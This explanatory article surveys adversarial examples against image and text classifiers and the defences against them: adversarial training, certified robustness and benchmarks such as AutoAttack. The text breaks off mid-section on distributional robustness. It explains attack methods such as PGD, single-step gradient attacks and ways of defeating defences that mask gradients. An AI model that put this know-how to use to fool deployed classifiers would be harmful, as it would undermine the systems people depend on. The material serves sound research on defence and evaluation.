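# Adversarial training, provably robust models and robust encodings as defences against small input changes

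## What does it mean for a model to be fragile, and what would count as robust?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. A person would usually miss or ignore the change, which might be a faint pattern laid over a photograph or a few misspelt words in a review. The models are mostly neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings, called weights, come from training on labelled examples. A network that sorts inputs into classes computes a score for each class and chooses the class with the highest score. It is fragile if a trivial change to the input makes a different class score highest. OpenAI has described adversarial examples as a concrete problem in AI safety that researchers can work on in the short term.

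The best-known example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took GoogLeNet, a network that recognises objects in photographs, and worked out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error. They then changed each value very slightly in the direction that increased it. The picture looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet went from 58% confidence in "panda" to 99% confidence in "gibbon". Small changes can also make a network fail across a whole collection of pictures. Locus Lab, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, attacked a network that correctly classified 95% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. The group used projected gradient descent, which searches repeatedly for changes that raise the model's error, and reduced the network's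 accuracy to 0%.

Text classifiers fail in a similar way. A reader can still understand "the movie was miserable" when it is misspelled as "thae mvie wis misreable". In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) tested BERT, a language model then widely used to classify text, on six language tasks. Its accuracy averaged 86.2% on the original sentences and 6.6% when a search program chose typos to mislead it.

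Ordinary training still produces fragile networks. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) compared vision networks that researchers use to predict the brain's responses to images. It found that very small adversarial noise sharply changed the predictions of standard networks, while networks trained to resist such noise were considerably more stable.

### Which changes count

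To measure a model's resistance to slight changes, we must first define which changes count as slight. An input's perturbation set contains every altered version that a defence is meant to withstand, and it normally includes the unaltered input too.

For images, researchers usually consider every input in a norm ball, which is the set of images within a distance ε (epsilon) of the original. An image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the strength of red, green and blue. Files commonly store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers divide them by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. The two most common measures of distance are maximum-change distance, written ℓ∞, which is the largest change to any single number, and Euclidean distance, written ℓ2, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

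A maximum-change radius of 8/255 therefore lets every colour value move up or down by as much as 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range, and all the values may move at once. A Euclidean radius instead limits the combined change across all the values. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 8/255 as the training radius for a maximum-change defence and measures a Euclidean defence at a radius of 0.25. Within that Euclidean radius, an attacker could move one colour value by 64 steps and leave the rest unchanged, or move all 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image by little more than one step each. The two radii allow quite different attacks, so a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

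Goodfellow and colleagues justified the smallest radii by arguing that if a camera or file format discards differences below 1/255, a classifier should not respond to them. That argument does not cover the radius of 8/255, which is justified instead by the observation that people do not notice the change. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a radius of 0.25 because each pixel is essentially ink or no ink and people can still read the digits easily. The norm ball is thus a convenient approximation of the changes a person would ignore, but it leaves some out. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) gives the example of a stop sign with stickers on it, which a person reads without trouble and a network may not. The stickers change a few pixels a great deal, so a small maximum-change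 ball does not contain that image.

Jones and colleagues built their perturbation set word by word, because distance in this sense does not suit sentences. The attacker may make at most one change to each word, by inserting a lowercase letter, deleting or replacing a letter, or swapping two neighbouring letters. The first and last letters must stay. Any combination of these choices across the sentence is allowed. Counting the original, "the" and "was" each have 78 versions, "movie" has 182 and "miserable" has 390. Multiplying these counts gives the 431,842,320 variants that Jones and colleagues report for the four-word sentence. The film reviews in one of their test collections averaged about 10^97 variants each.

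### Why small changes add up

A linear classifier shows how changes too small to notice can have a large joint effect. Suppose a model multiplies each input number xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results and a constant, and gives the right answer whenever the total is positive. An attacker may change each input by at most ε. Lowering an input with a positive weight reduces the score, and so does raising an input with a negative weight. If the attacker picks the harmful direction every time, all the contributions pull the same way:

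largest fall in the score = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the score falls by 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 1, although no single input contributes more than 0.001. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and typically shift the score by about 0.03, which is why a model can do well on noisy images and still fail badly under attack. Images are especially vulnerable because they have many inputs, and the damage grows with the number of inputs while the limit on each change stays fixed. A Euclidean limit allows a much smaller fall, at most the radius times the Euclidean length of the list of weights, or about 0.03 for a radius of 0.1.

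Goodfellow and colleagues checked the arithmetic on logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original digits and 99% on digits altered by up to 0.25 per pixel. They also argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. To support this, they computed harmful changes as if each network were linear, and those changes fooled the networks. One network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

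*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenged that explanation. It examined how trained networks behave along the path from an input to its altered version and found significant non-linear behaviour even over such short distances, with more of it in the harmful direction than in random ones. The linear example still proves that a large number of inputs is enough to make a model fragile, but it probably doesn't fully explain why deep networks are fragile.

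### Four measures of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly under every change in the perturbation set, so a single misclassified variant out of millions is enough for an input to count as a failure. In symbols, for a model f, an input x with true label y and a perturbation set B(x), x counts towards robust accuracy only if f(x′) = y for all x′ in B(x).

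Defenders want to know a model's robust accuracy, but it usually can't be measured exactly, so researchers estimate it from above and below. Attack accuracy is the model's accuracy against one particular search for harmful changes. Finding a misclassified variant proves that an input is not robust, but the search can miss such variants. Attack accuracy therefore counts every robust input and possibly some fragile ones, so any error is an overestimate of robust accuracy. Locus Lab warns that a weak attack with badly chosen settings can make a defence look successful, and lists a series of papers in which stronger attacks defeated earlier defences.

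Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which someone has proved correctness under every allowed change. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* has a typical criterion: an example counts at a given radius only if the true class provably keeps a lead over every other class. A sound method never proves a false statement, so each certified input really is robust. But the method may fail to find a proof for an input that is robust, and certified accuracy can then only underestimate. Putting the pieces together:

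certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy

Robust accuracy also cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the unaltered input belongs to its own perturbation set.

A toy problem from Locus Lab shows how clean, robust and certified accuracy can differ. A small network sorted twelve points in a plane into two classes without error, so its clean accuracy was 12 out of 12. The perturbation set of each point was a square around it. A certification method proved 8 of the points safe. Three of the other four were fragile, because the boundary between the classes cut through their squares. The fourth was safe, as the plot showed, but the method's approximations were too coarse to prove it. Robust accuracy was therefore 9 out of 12, and certified accuracy was 8. An attack that found only two of the three fragile points would have overestimated robust accuracy as 10.

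On real data, we can't read robust accuracy off a plot. BERT's 6.6% under typos is an attack accuracy, so its robust accuracy is 6.6% or lower. Certified accuracy instead gives a lower bound. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified defences, reports a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 49.8% and a certified accuracy of 34.9% at a maximum-change radius of 8/255. The network classifies about 15% of the images correctly but has no certificate for them, so we don't know whether some change within that radius would cause an error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, makes a similar point. Accuracy against known attacks can drop under a stronger one, while certificates are rigorous but often conservative. Comparing one defence's attack accuracy with another's certified accuracy is therefore unfair to the certified one.

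### Why the exact figure is hard to compute

Most of the theory concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If we know which units are passing a number on and which are returning zero, the whole network reduces to linear arithmetic, and finding the worst input is easy. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ such combinations, and a plain case-by-case method may have to try them all.

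Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that probably no method is fast for every network. They showed how to translate any 3-SAT problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a long list of conditions, into a ReLU network. Each condition becomes a small group of units that outputs 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and a final unit adds these outputs. The total can reach the number of conditions only if some input satisfies them all. A method that checked every network quickly could therefore also solve 3-SAT and every other problem in the class NP quickly, which almost all computer scientists think is impossible.

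Later results make it unlikely that verification is hard only for unusual networks or unusual perturbation sets. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, showed that it stays hard for networks with two layers and one output, over any region of inputs that has some interior, as every norm ball of positive radius does. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves hardness for networks that take a single number as input and are only four units wide, though they may be deep. The hard cases also don't seem to depend on exact coincidences among the weights. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, added a little random noise to every weight and proved, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that no exact method becomes fast on all the resulting networks.

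These statements concern the worst case, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to check. Katz and colleagues themselves verified several properties of prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 ReLUs, and so up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, but their program could ignore many of the units during the search. Unless P = NP, no exact method can be guaranteed to run fast on every network. For sentences, the perturbation set is finite, but running a model on 10^97 versions of a film review is also impractical.

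### A constant answer can be a wrong one

A proof of robustness shows only that a network's answer stays the same for all inputs within a given distance. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that a proof needs a precise mathematical statement. We can state precisely that an answer does not change within some distance, but not that a picture shows a dog. If someone could write down exactly which arrays of pixels show dogs, there would probably be no need for a network. A classifier that answers "dog" to everything is perfectly robust by this definition. If a network misreads a photograph, a proof of robustness establishes that it misreads every nearby photograph too.

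Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting an input only if the answer also matches a label, typically one that a person supplied. That works for a test set, but a new image in use has no label, so a certificate can guarantee only that the network would give the same answer for all the neighbours. Even on the test set, the measure relies on the label being correct throughout the perturbation set. This is reasonable for invisible changes to a photograph and a little less so for typos, since replacing a single letter turns "loved" into "lived".

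### Three responses

Since the worst case is so hard to compute, developers have to train against estimates of it. In adversarial training, they search for harmful changes during training and teach the model to answer correctly on the worst ones found. In certified training, they compute a provable upper limit on the model's worst-case error and adjust the weights to keep that limit low. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, describe the first method as approaching the worst-case error from below and the second as approaching it from above. With a robust encoding, developers keep the usual training procedure and add a fixed step in front of the model that translates an input and its altered versions into the same code, or one of a few codes.

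## How does adversarial training work, and how far has it got?

Ordinary training aims for a low average error on the training examples. Adversarial training aims for a low average error after the worst allowed change to each example. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, state the goal in its usual form:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

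Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and S for the set of allowed changes δ. L is the loss, which measures how badly the network did. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label, which is 0.11 for a probability of 90% and 2.3 for a probability of 10%. Developers train on the loss because it changes smoothly with the weights, whereas accuracy stays the same until a prediction changes.

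The attacker picks the input change δ to make the loss high, and the developer picks the network's parameters θ to make the resulting loss low, so researchers call this a min-max problem. Finding the exact maximum is about as hard as verifying the network, so developers use an approximate search instead. A network can therefore do well throughout training and still fail on changes that the search never reached.

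### One step of training

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues made the basis of adversarial training in 2017. Bartoldson and colleagues use typical settings for CIFAR-10, with a maximum change (radius) of 8/255 per colour value and ten attack steps of 2/255 each.

The search starts by adding a random amount, between −8 and +8 levels, to each of the image's 3,072 colour values. The starting point therefore differs each time the image is used, so the network cannot memorise one altered copy. The program then computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as each colour value increases. It keeps only the sign of each rate and moves every value 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss. As in the linear classifier, using only the sign makes sense because many small pushes in harmful directions add up.

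Some values may now lie outside the norm ball, so the program projects the image back, which here just means resetting any change larger than 8 levels to 8. Suppose a value starts at +3 and the gradient is positive every time. It goes to +5, then +7, then +9, which the projection cuts to +8, and it stays there. In symbols, with α as the step size:

δ ← project onto S ( δ + α × sign(gradient of L with respect to δ) )

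Ten steps can move a value 20 levels, and the norm ball is 16 levels wide, so any value can reach either edge from its random start.

The weights change only after the tenth attack step. The program then computes the loss on a batch of one or two thousand altered images, still with their original labels, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The attack has to run again for the next batch, because changes that caused errors with the old weights may not cause them with the new ones. Sinha and colleagues proposed a distributional version in 2017, in which the attacker can instead shift the training data as a whole by a limited amount.

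### One attack step or ten

PGD builds on the fast gradient sign method, which needs less computation because it takes a single step of the full radius from the original image. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method on the panda. When they trained their digit network on images produced this way, its error on single-step attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Training against a single-step attack can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network's loss surface changes so that the step lands on a harmless change while harmful ones remain elsewhere in the norm ball. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained with the fast gradient sign method at a radius of 4/255 kept 61.58% accuracy under a strong attack, but the same recipe at 10/255 left 0.00%. Clean accuracy stays high when such a collapse happens. A random start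 before the single step did not prevent it. Two more recent single-step methods did, but they reached only 22.50% and 25.89% accuracy under attack at that radius.

Researchers persist with single-step attacks because they take less computation. Bartoldson and colleagues measured computation in forward passes, each of which turns an image into class scores. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of about three, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass that works out how each weight affected the loss. Each attack step takes about two, since it needs only the gradient for the image. Training with ten attack steps takes 27, nine times as much as ordinary training: 20 for the attack, one for an extra pass on the unaltered image, and six for the weight update, which processes both the altered and the unaltered image. By the same accounting, a single attack step followed by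 an ordinary update would take about five.

### TRADES

The unaltered image appears in that calculation because many leading systems use a different loss from the one in the min-max formula. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2019 under the name TRADES:

loss = L(f(x), y) + β × the maximum over x′ in B(x) of D(f(x), f(x′))

The first part is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. In the second, D measures how far the network's class probabilities move when x becomes x′. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The search looks for the change that moves the probabilities most, regardless of the label. β sets the weight given to stability relative to being right on the original image.

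A two-class example shows the effect of β. One network gives the correct class a probability of 90% on the original image and 60% on the altered one. A second network gives it 70% on both, so its loss is 0.36 whatever the value of β. For the first network, the ordinary loss is 0.11 and the difference D is 0.23. Its total loss is 0.33 with β = 1, slightly better than the second network's, but 1.24 with β = 5, which is far worse. A high β therefore pushes training towards less confident but steadier predictions.

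In practice, putting more weight on stability (a higher β) doesn't always make a network more robust. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained one network on CIFAR-10 with five values of β. Raising β from 2 to 6 steadily lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%. Accuracy under attack barely changed, rising from 71.22% at β = 2 to a peak of 71.31% at β = 3, then falling to 70.69%. Other researchers had found that 5 was the best value for a different kind of network, so developers have to tune β for each design.

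### Why surviving an attack proves nothing

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports a network trained with single-step adversarial training that withstood a fifty-step PGD attack on 51.31% of test images at a radius of 8/255. Under a stronger combination of attacks, the same network withstood 42.43%. The weaker test had overstated its robustness by nearly nine percentage points.

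The error can be much larger, because some defences disrupt the search for harmful changes without removing them. A gradient-based attack is like walking uphill in fog by feeling the slope underfoot. If a defence turns the slope into tiny stairs, the walker feels flat ground and stops, though the summit is as near as before. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found this effect, which they called obfuscated gradients, in seven of nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. Some made the gradient useless by rounding the input or otherwise breaking it into discrete pieces, some added randomness, and some used such long chains of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded.

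Where a defence had a step with no usable gradient, they ran the step normally in the forward direction and used a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. Against a random defence, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. Adversarial training with PGD was among the defences in which they found no such obstacle to computing gradients, which is a large part of why it became the standard approach.

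Defenders responded by testing their methods with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. Even so, in 2020 Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen of the recently published defences they examined, most of which had been tested this way. The defenders had often adapted an existing attack in a way that missed their own defence's weakness. Defenders also have an incentive not to find stronger attacks, since a more successful attack makes their defence look worse.

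### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein addressed part of the problem in 2020 with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are improved versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, and one of these pushes the image towards particular wrong classes. The third searches for the smallest change that moves the image into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. A defence that hides its gradients may stop the first three, but Square Attack can still succeed.

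RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests published defences with AutoAttack. It generally admits only models that have usable gradients, behave deterministically and run no optimisation loop while classifying. The organisers exclude other defences because they often make gradient-based attacks harder without substantially improving robustness. They also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, to prevent defences from ranking highly merely because they were fitted to AutoAttack. A separate column lists each model's lowest accuracy under any known attack.

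That column is worth reading before the AutoAttack one. A 2021 defence that added a layer based on differential equations to an existing robust network scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Images produced by attacking the original network lowered the modified network's score to 64.20%. A defence that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when attackers restarted their searches more often, and an adaptive attack reduced another network of the same design to 0.16%. Three defences from 2019 and 2020 have clean accuracies of around 90% but score less than 0.3% under AutoAttack.

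AutoAttack accuracy is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and for nearly all of the 98 defended models on the CIFAR-10 board, nobody knows how far below it the true figure lies. One exception is a network from 2020 that came with proofs. Its certified accuracy is 32.24% and its AutoAttack accuracy is 32.64%, so its robust accuracy must lie between the two, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

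### Where the results stand

RobustBench's undefended network classifies 94.78% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly, but none when AutoAttack can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Under AutoAttack, the PGD-trained network of Madry and colleagues reaches 44.04% accuracy, and the 2019 TRADES network reaches 53.08% with a very slightly smaller limit on the changes. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* reached 65.87% in 2020 with a larger network and additional data. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* reached 70.69% in 2023. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024, with 93.68% accuracy on unmodified images.

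Much of the recent progress came from adding training data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and networks that learn to resist attacks on those images often fail to resist attacks on new ones. Researchers now use diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, to make tens or hundreds of millions of additional examples. Wu and colleagues measured the effect by varying the share of synthetic images while keeping the rest of the training fixed. With original images only, their network's accuracy was 77.16% on clean images and 56.85% under forty-step PGD. When nine in ten training images were synthetic, these figures rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. Since more data improved both, the tension between clean and robust accuracy is at least partly due to a shortage of examples.

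The highest AutoAttack figure on the board is 75.28%, for a network with a clean accuracy of 93.60%. Its developers took the 73.71% network of Bartoldson and colleagues and added an operation that smooths out small variations in its internal signals. But a stronger attack, using the approximation trick from 2018, lowers the figure to 73.10%, below the original network's figure. RobustBench records the same pattern on its board for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. There, the addition appeared to raise a network's figure from 42.67% to 44.78%, but the stronger attack lowered it to 42.25%. So there is no good evidence that the addition makes either network more robust.

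Some newer results are not on the leaderboard. The largest network that Wu and colleagues trained, a vision transformer, which splits a picture into patches and compares them with one another, reached 95.76% clean and 74.97% AutoAttack accuracy. That is the best AutoAttack figure here for a single adversarially trained network without later additions. Training took 10,000 passes through the training set, compared with 2,000 for the smaller version. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) started from that smaller version and also used the internal features of a diffusion model to guide training. This raised clean accuracy from 94.35% to 95.13% and AutoAttack accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03%, a useful gain that still falls short of the larger network's results.

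*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a larger number, 76.63% on CIFAR-10, for a randomised model with no adversarial training, and 50.44% on CIFAR-100. It used the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised defences, which averages gradients over repeated runs, in this case 20. The leaderboard excludes randomised models, and these figures should not be ranked with the others. Randomness was one of the original sources of obfuscated gradients, so the model needs to be tested with attacks designed for it before anyone can rely on the results.

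### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Papers on robustness usually compare a new defence with older ones, which makes it hard to see what a user gives up by defending a model at all. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all 186 defended models on four RobustBench boards with undefended networks of the same or a similar design. The table below gives the average gaps in percentage points, and its final column uses only pairs with exactly the same design. ImageNet is a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

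| Test and radius | Defended models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean AutoAttack accuracy | Gap to matched undefended network | Gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum change 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, maximum change 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, maximum change 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 | 8.52 |

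The average defended network on the main CIFAR-10 board thus misclassifies about seven or eight more ordinary images per hundred than it would without the defence, but it withstands AutoAttack on about half the images. Accuracy on ordinary images drops much more on CIFAR-100. With a hundred classes, many pairs look alike, and a norm ball of the same size is more likely to reach a neighbouring class.

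These averages include many old models. The ten most robust models on the main CIFAR-10 board have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, 5.85 points below the 99.50% of the best undefended network of any design. Bunzel ranks first the network with 93.60% clean and 75.28% AutoAttack accuracy, using the AutoAttack column as given and leaving out the later figure of 73.10%. This choice doesn't affect the clean-accuracy gaps.

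Bunzel could match defended models to undefended ones only approximately, using the exact design for 90 models and a related one for 94, with no match for the remaining two. Even for exact matches, the accuracy gap depends on how the undefended network was trained. For one common design, Bunzel uses a reference accuracy of 96.0%, from the paper that introduced it, but RobustBench's undefended network of that design scores 94.78%. Using the lower figure would shrink the gap by more than a percentage point for every model compared with it. Many of the best defended networks were also trained on synthetic images that the reference networks never had, so robustness probably lowers accuracy by more than the measured gap.

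### Would more computing power be enough?

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether the gap between about 74% and perfect robustness is a matter of scale. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generator settings of differing quality. They then fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test images. For synthetic data as good as real CIFAR-10 images, it is:

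loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink slowly as the network and the dataset grow. Halving the first takes a network about 18 times larger. The last term, 0.48, is constant. For 316 million weights and 100 million images, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.14 and 0.48, so most of the remaining loss cannot be removed by enlarging the network or the dataset.

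Across their runs, accuracy under attack fell almost linearly as the loss rose, so they used a straight line to convert losses into accuracies. The predicted plateau is a loss of 0.48, or about 90% accuracy. Getting close to it would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, which they estimate would keep 25,000 high-end processors busy for about 3,000 years. Their record network used a little over 10^21 operations.

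The formula correctly predicted the results for two generator settings that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit. It also implied that the previous record holder was too large for its training budget, so they trained a network less than a third of its size on more images with the same amount of computation. This improved AutoAttack accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. The formula therefore works well near the data, but the plateau is less certain because it lies some 15 points above any accuracy they observed. An alternative formula fitted to the same experiments has a permanent term of 0.52, which the same line converts to about 87%. Both fits also depend on the training method of 2024, and a better method could change the constants. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress needs better algorithms and designs more than additional computing power.

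### When the attack changes what the picture shows

A plateau below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer matched their labels. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions and then the originals, rating their confidence in each label as high or low. GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, also labelled the attacked versions.

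The three people were on average 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals. If we assume that they would have labelled the other 7,371 images perfectly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, which is the source of the claim that roughly 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels. Under a stricter test for invalid images, an image still counts as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

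This undermines the usual justification for the norm ball, which is that a person would ignore any change inside it. At 8/255 on 32 × 32 pictures, that is false for a noticeable share of images. The problem seems to grow as defences improve. An undefended network responds to patterns that people don't see, so an attacker can fool it with faint noise. To fool a robust network, the attacker often has to change the shapes and textures that people also rely on.

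Removing the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%, so people remain well ahead. The human figures are rough, because three colleagues are not a representative sample and the attack targeted only the network. People might do worse against an attack designed to fool them. The 90% plateau is suggestively close to the 90% human accuracy, but both numbers are uncertain by at least a few points, and the match could be partly luck.

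### Does ordinary training data help?

The synthetic images in these experiments help networks that are already trained against attacks. It is less clear that training on more ordinary pictures alone makes a network robust. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks were visible changes that would not stop a person recognising the picture, such as overlaid geometric patterns, colour shifts, blur and artistic renderings. None used gradients or stayed within a norm ball, so the results provide little evidence about AutoAttack accuracy.

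They measured the share of correctly classified images that a model got wrong after the images were changed. This share fell by 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in the number of weights. But large models tend to be trained on large datasets. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, a tenfold increase in weights still lowered the share by 12.53 points, while a tenfold increase in data lowered it by only 0.46 points, or about two points over the whole range from 1.2 million to 22 billion images.

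The quality of the data seems to matter more than these averages suggest. The best model, DINOv2-G, failed on 10.3% of changed images after training on 142 million carefully selected pictures, and models trained on about 155 times as many did no better. The models also differ in design and training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection. Still, it gives no reason to expect that training on more pictures will by itself make models robust.

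### A geometric explanation

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a reason why progress has been so slow. For each class, they consider the set of all possible images that a network assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence. The images a person would call cats make up a tiny part of the space of possible images, most of which looks like television static. If the network's set of "cats" instead extends through nearly the whole space, every picture of a dog will have one of the network's "cats" close by.

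To measure these sets, Salvatore and colleagues started from images of random noise and changed each one until the network was more than 90% confident that it belonged to the chosen class. They then counted the directions in which the resulting images varied substantially. Their main measure, the participation ratio, is (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²), where λ is the variance in each direction. If the images vary equally in k directions and not at all in others, the ratio is k.

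Measured by this ratio, the images that an undefended CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to a class had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072. Real photographs of any one class had about 10, or about 20 by another method of counting. Volume typically grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the network confidently labels exponentially more images as cats than people do. These images mostly look like noise. Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch between networks and people exponential misalignment.

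They illustrated the link with fragility using a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a 3,072-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random point in that space to the ellipsoid falls as d rises, from about 500 when d is small to about 50 when d is 3,072. The squared distance between two random points is about 512, so a low-dimensional ellipsoid is about as far from a typical image as another random image is.

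If the explanation is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional classes, and measurements on 18 CIFAR-10 networks are consistent with this. The most robust network had a participation ratio of about 250, far below that of the undefended network but still about 25 times that of real photographs. In a network with an AutoAttack accuracy of 71.07%, the three classes with the lowest ratios were horse (140), dog (133) and deer (80). When the search started from noise and aimed for those classes, it sometimes produced a recognisable animal.

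However, the measured dimension may partly be another measure of how easily small changes fool the network. The search for images starts from noise, which varies in every direction, and stops as soon as the network is confident. If the network is fragile, the search stops while the image is still almost pure noise, so the measured dimension is high. It is also possible that adversarial training lowers the dimension as a side effect of making networks robust. None of the 18 networks was trained to have low-dimensional classes, so a more direct test would be to train one that way and see whether it withstands attack.

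## What does the distributional form of adversarial training guarantee?

Adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD) offers no guarantee, because the search may miss the worst change to an image. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) altered the problem so that a simple search provably finds the worst change, as long as the network is smooth and the changes are small. They could then use the search results to calculate an upper limit on the model's average loss under attack. In 2020, they and Riccardo Volpi published an expanded version with more severe tests of the guarantee.

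### The cost of moving a distribution

The method treats the data as a distribution P₀, which describes how often each possible pair of image and label occurs. The attacker may replace P₀ with a nearby distribution P, rather than altering each image within its own norm ball.

Sinha and colleagues measure closeness by Wasserstein distance, the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into the other. Blanchet (2021) introduces the idea in a tutorial by asking for the cheapest way to move a pile of sand into a sinkhole. Suppose half the sand lies at position 0 and half at position 1, and we want half at 1 and half at 2. Moving a grain costs the square of the distance. If we shift all the sand one place to the right, the average cost is 1. If we leave the sand at 1 alone and carry the rest from 0 to 2, half the sand costs 4 and the average is 2. Shifting everything is cheaper, so the Wasserstein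 distance is 1. In symbols:

W(P, P₀) = the minimum, over all ways of pairing P with P₀, of the average cost c(z, z₀)

For images, Sinha and colleagues mostly use the squared Euclidean distance as the cost. They make the cost infinite if the label changes, so the attacker can alter an image but not its correct label. A developer can also assign an infinite cost to changes outside a small region, which would model a sticker on a road sign.

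Some other measures of distance between distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, are useful mainly when the attacker can only change how often existing images occur. A distribution at a small Wasserstein distance from the data can consist entirely of new images, which a defence against adversarial examples has to cover.

### Replacing a budget with a price

The natural goal is to minimise the worst average loss over all distributions within some budget ρ (rho):

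minimise over θ: the maximum, over P with W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ, of the average loss under P

For deep networks this is intractable, so Sinha and colleagues gave up fixing the budget in advance. They charge the attacker a price γ (gamma) for each unit of cost instead:

minimise over θ: the maximum over P of [ the average loss under P − γ × W(P, P₀) ]

A high price discourages large changes, so a large γ corresponds to a small ρ. The new problem still seems to require a search over all distributions. But the attacker now pays separately for each input and no longer has to divide a fixed budget among them, so the best change to one input doesn't depend on the others. The maximum is therefore just the average of a quantity called the surrogate loss, which we can compute for one input z₀ at a time:

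φ(z₀) = the maximum over z of [ loss(z) − γ × c(z, z₀) ]

A duality theorem connects the price back to the budget:

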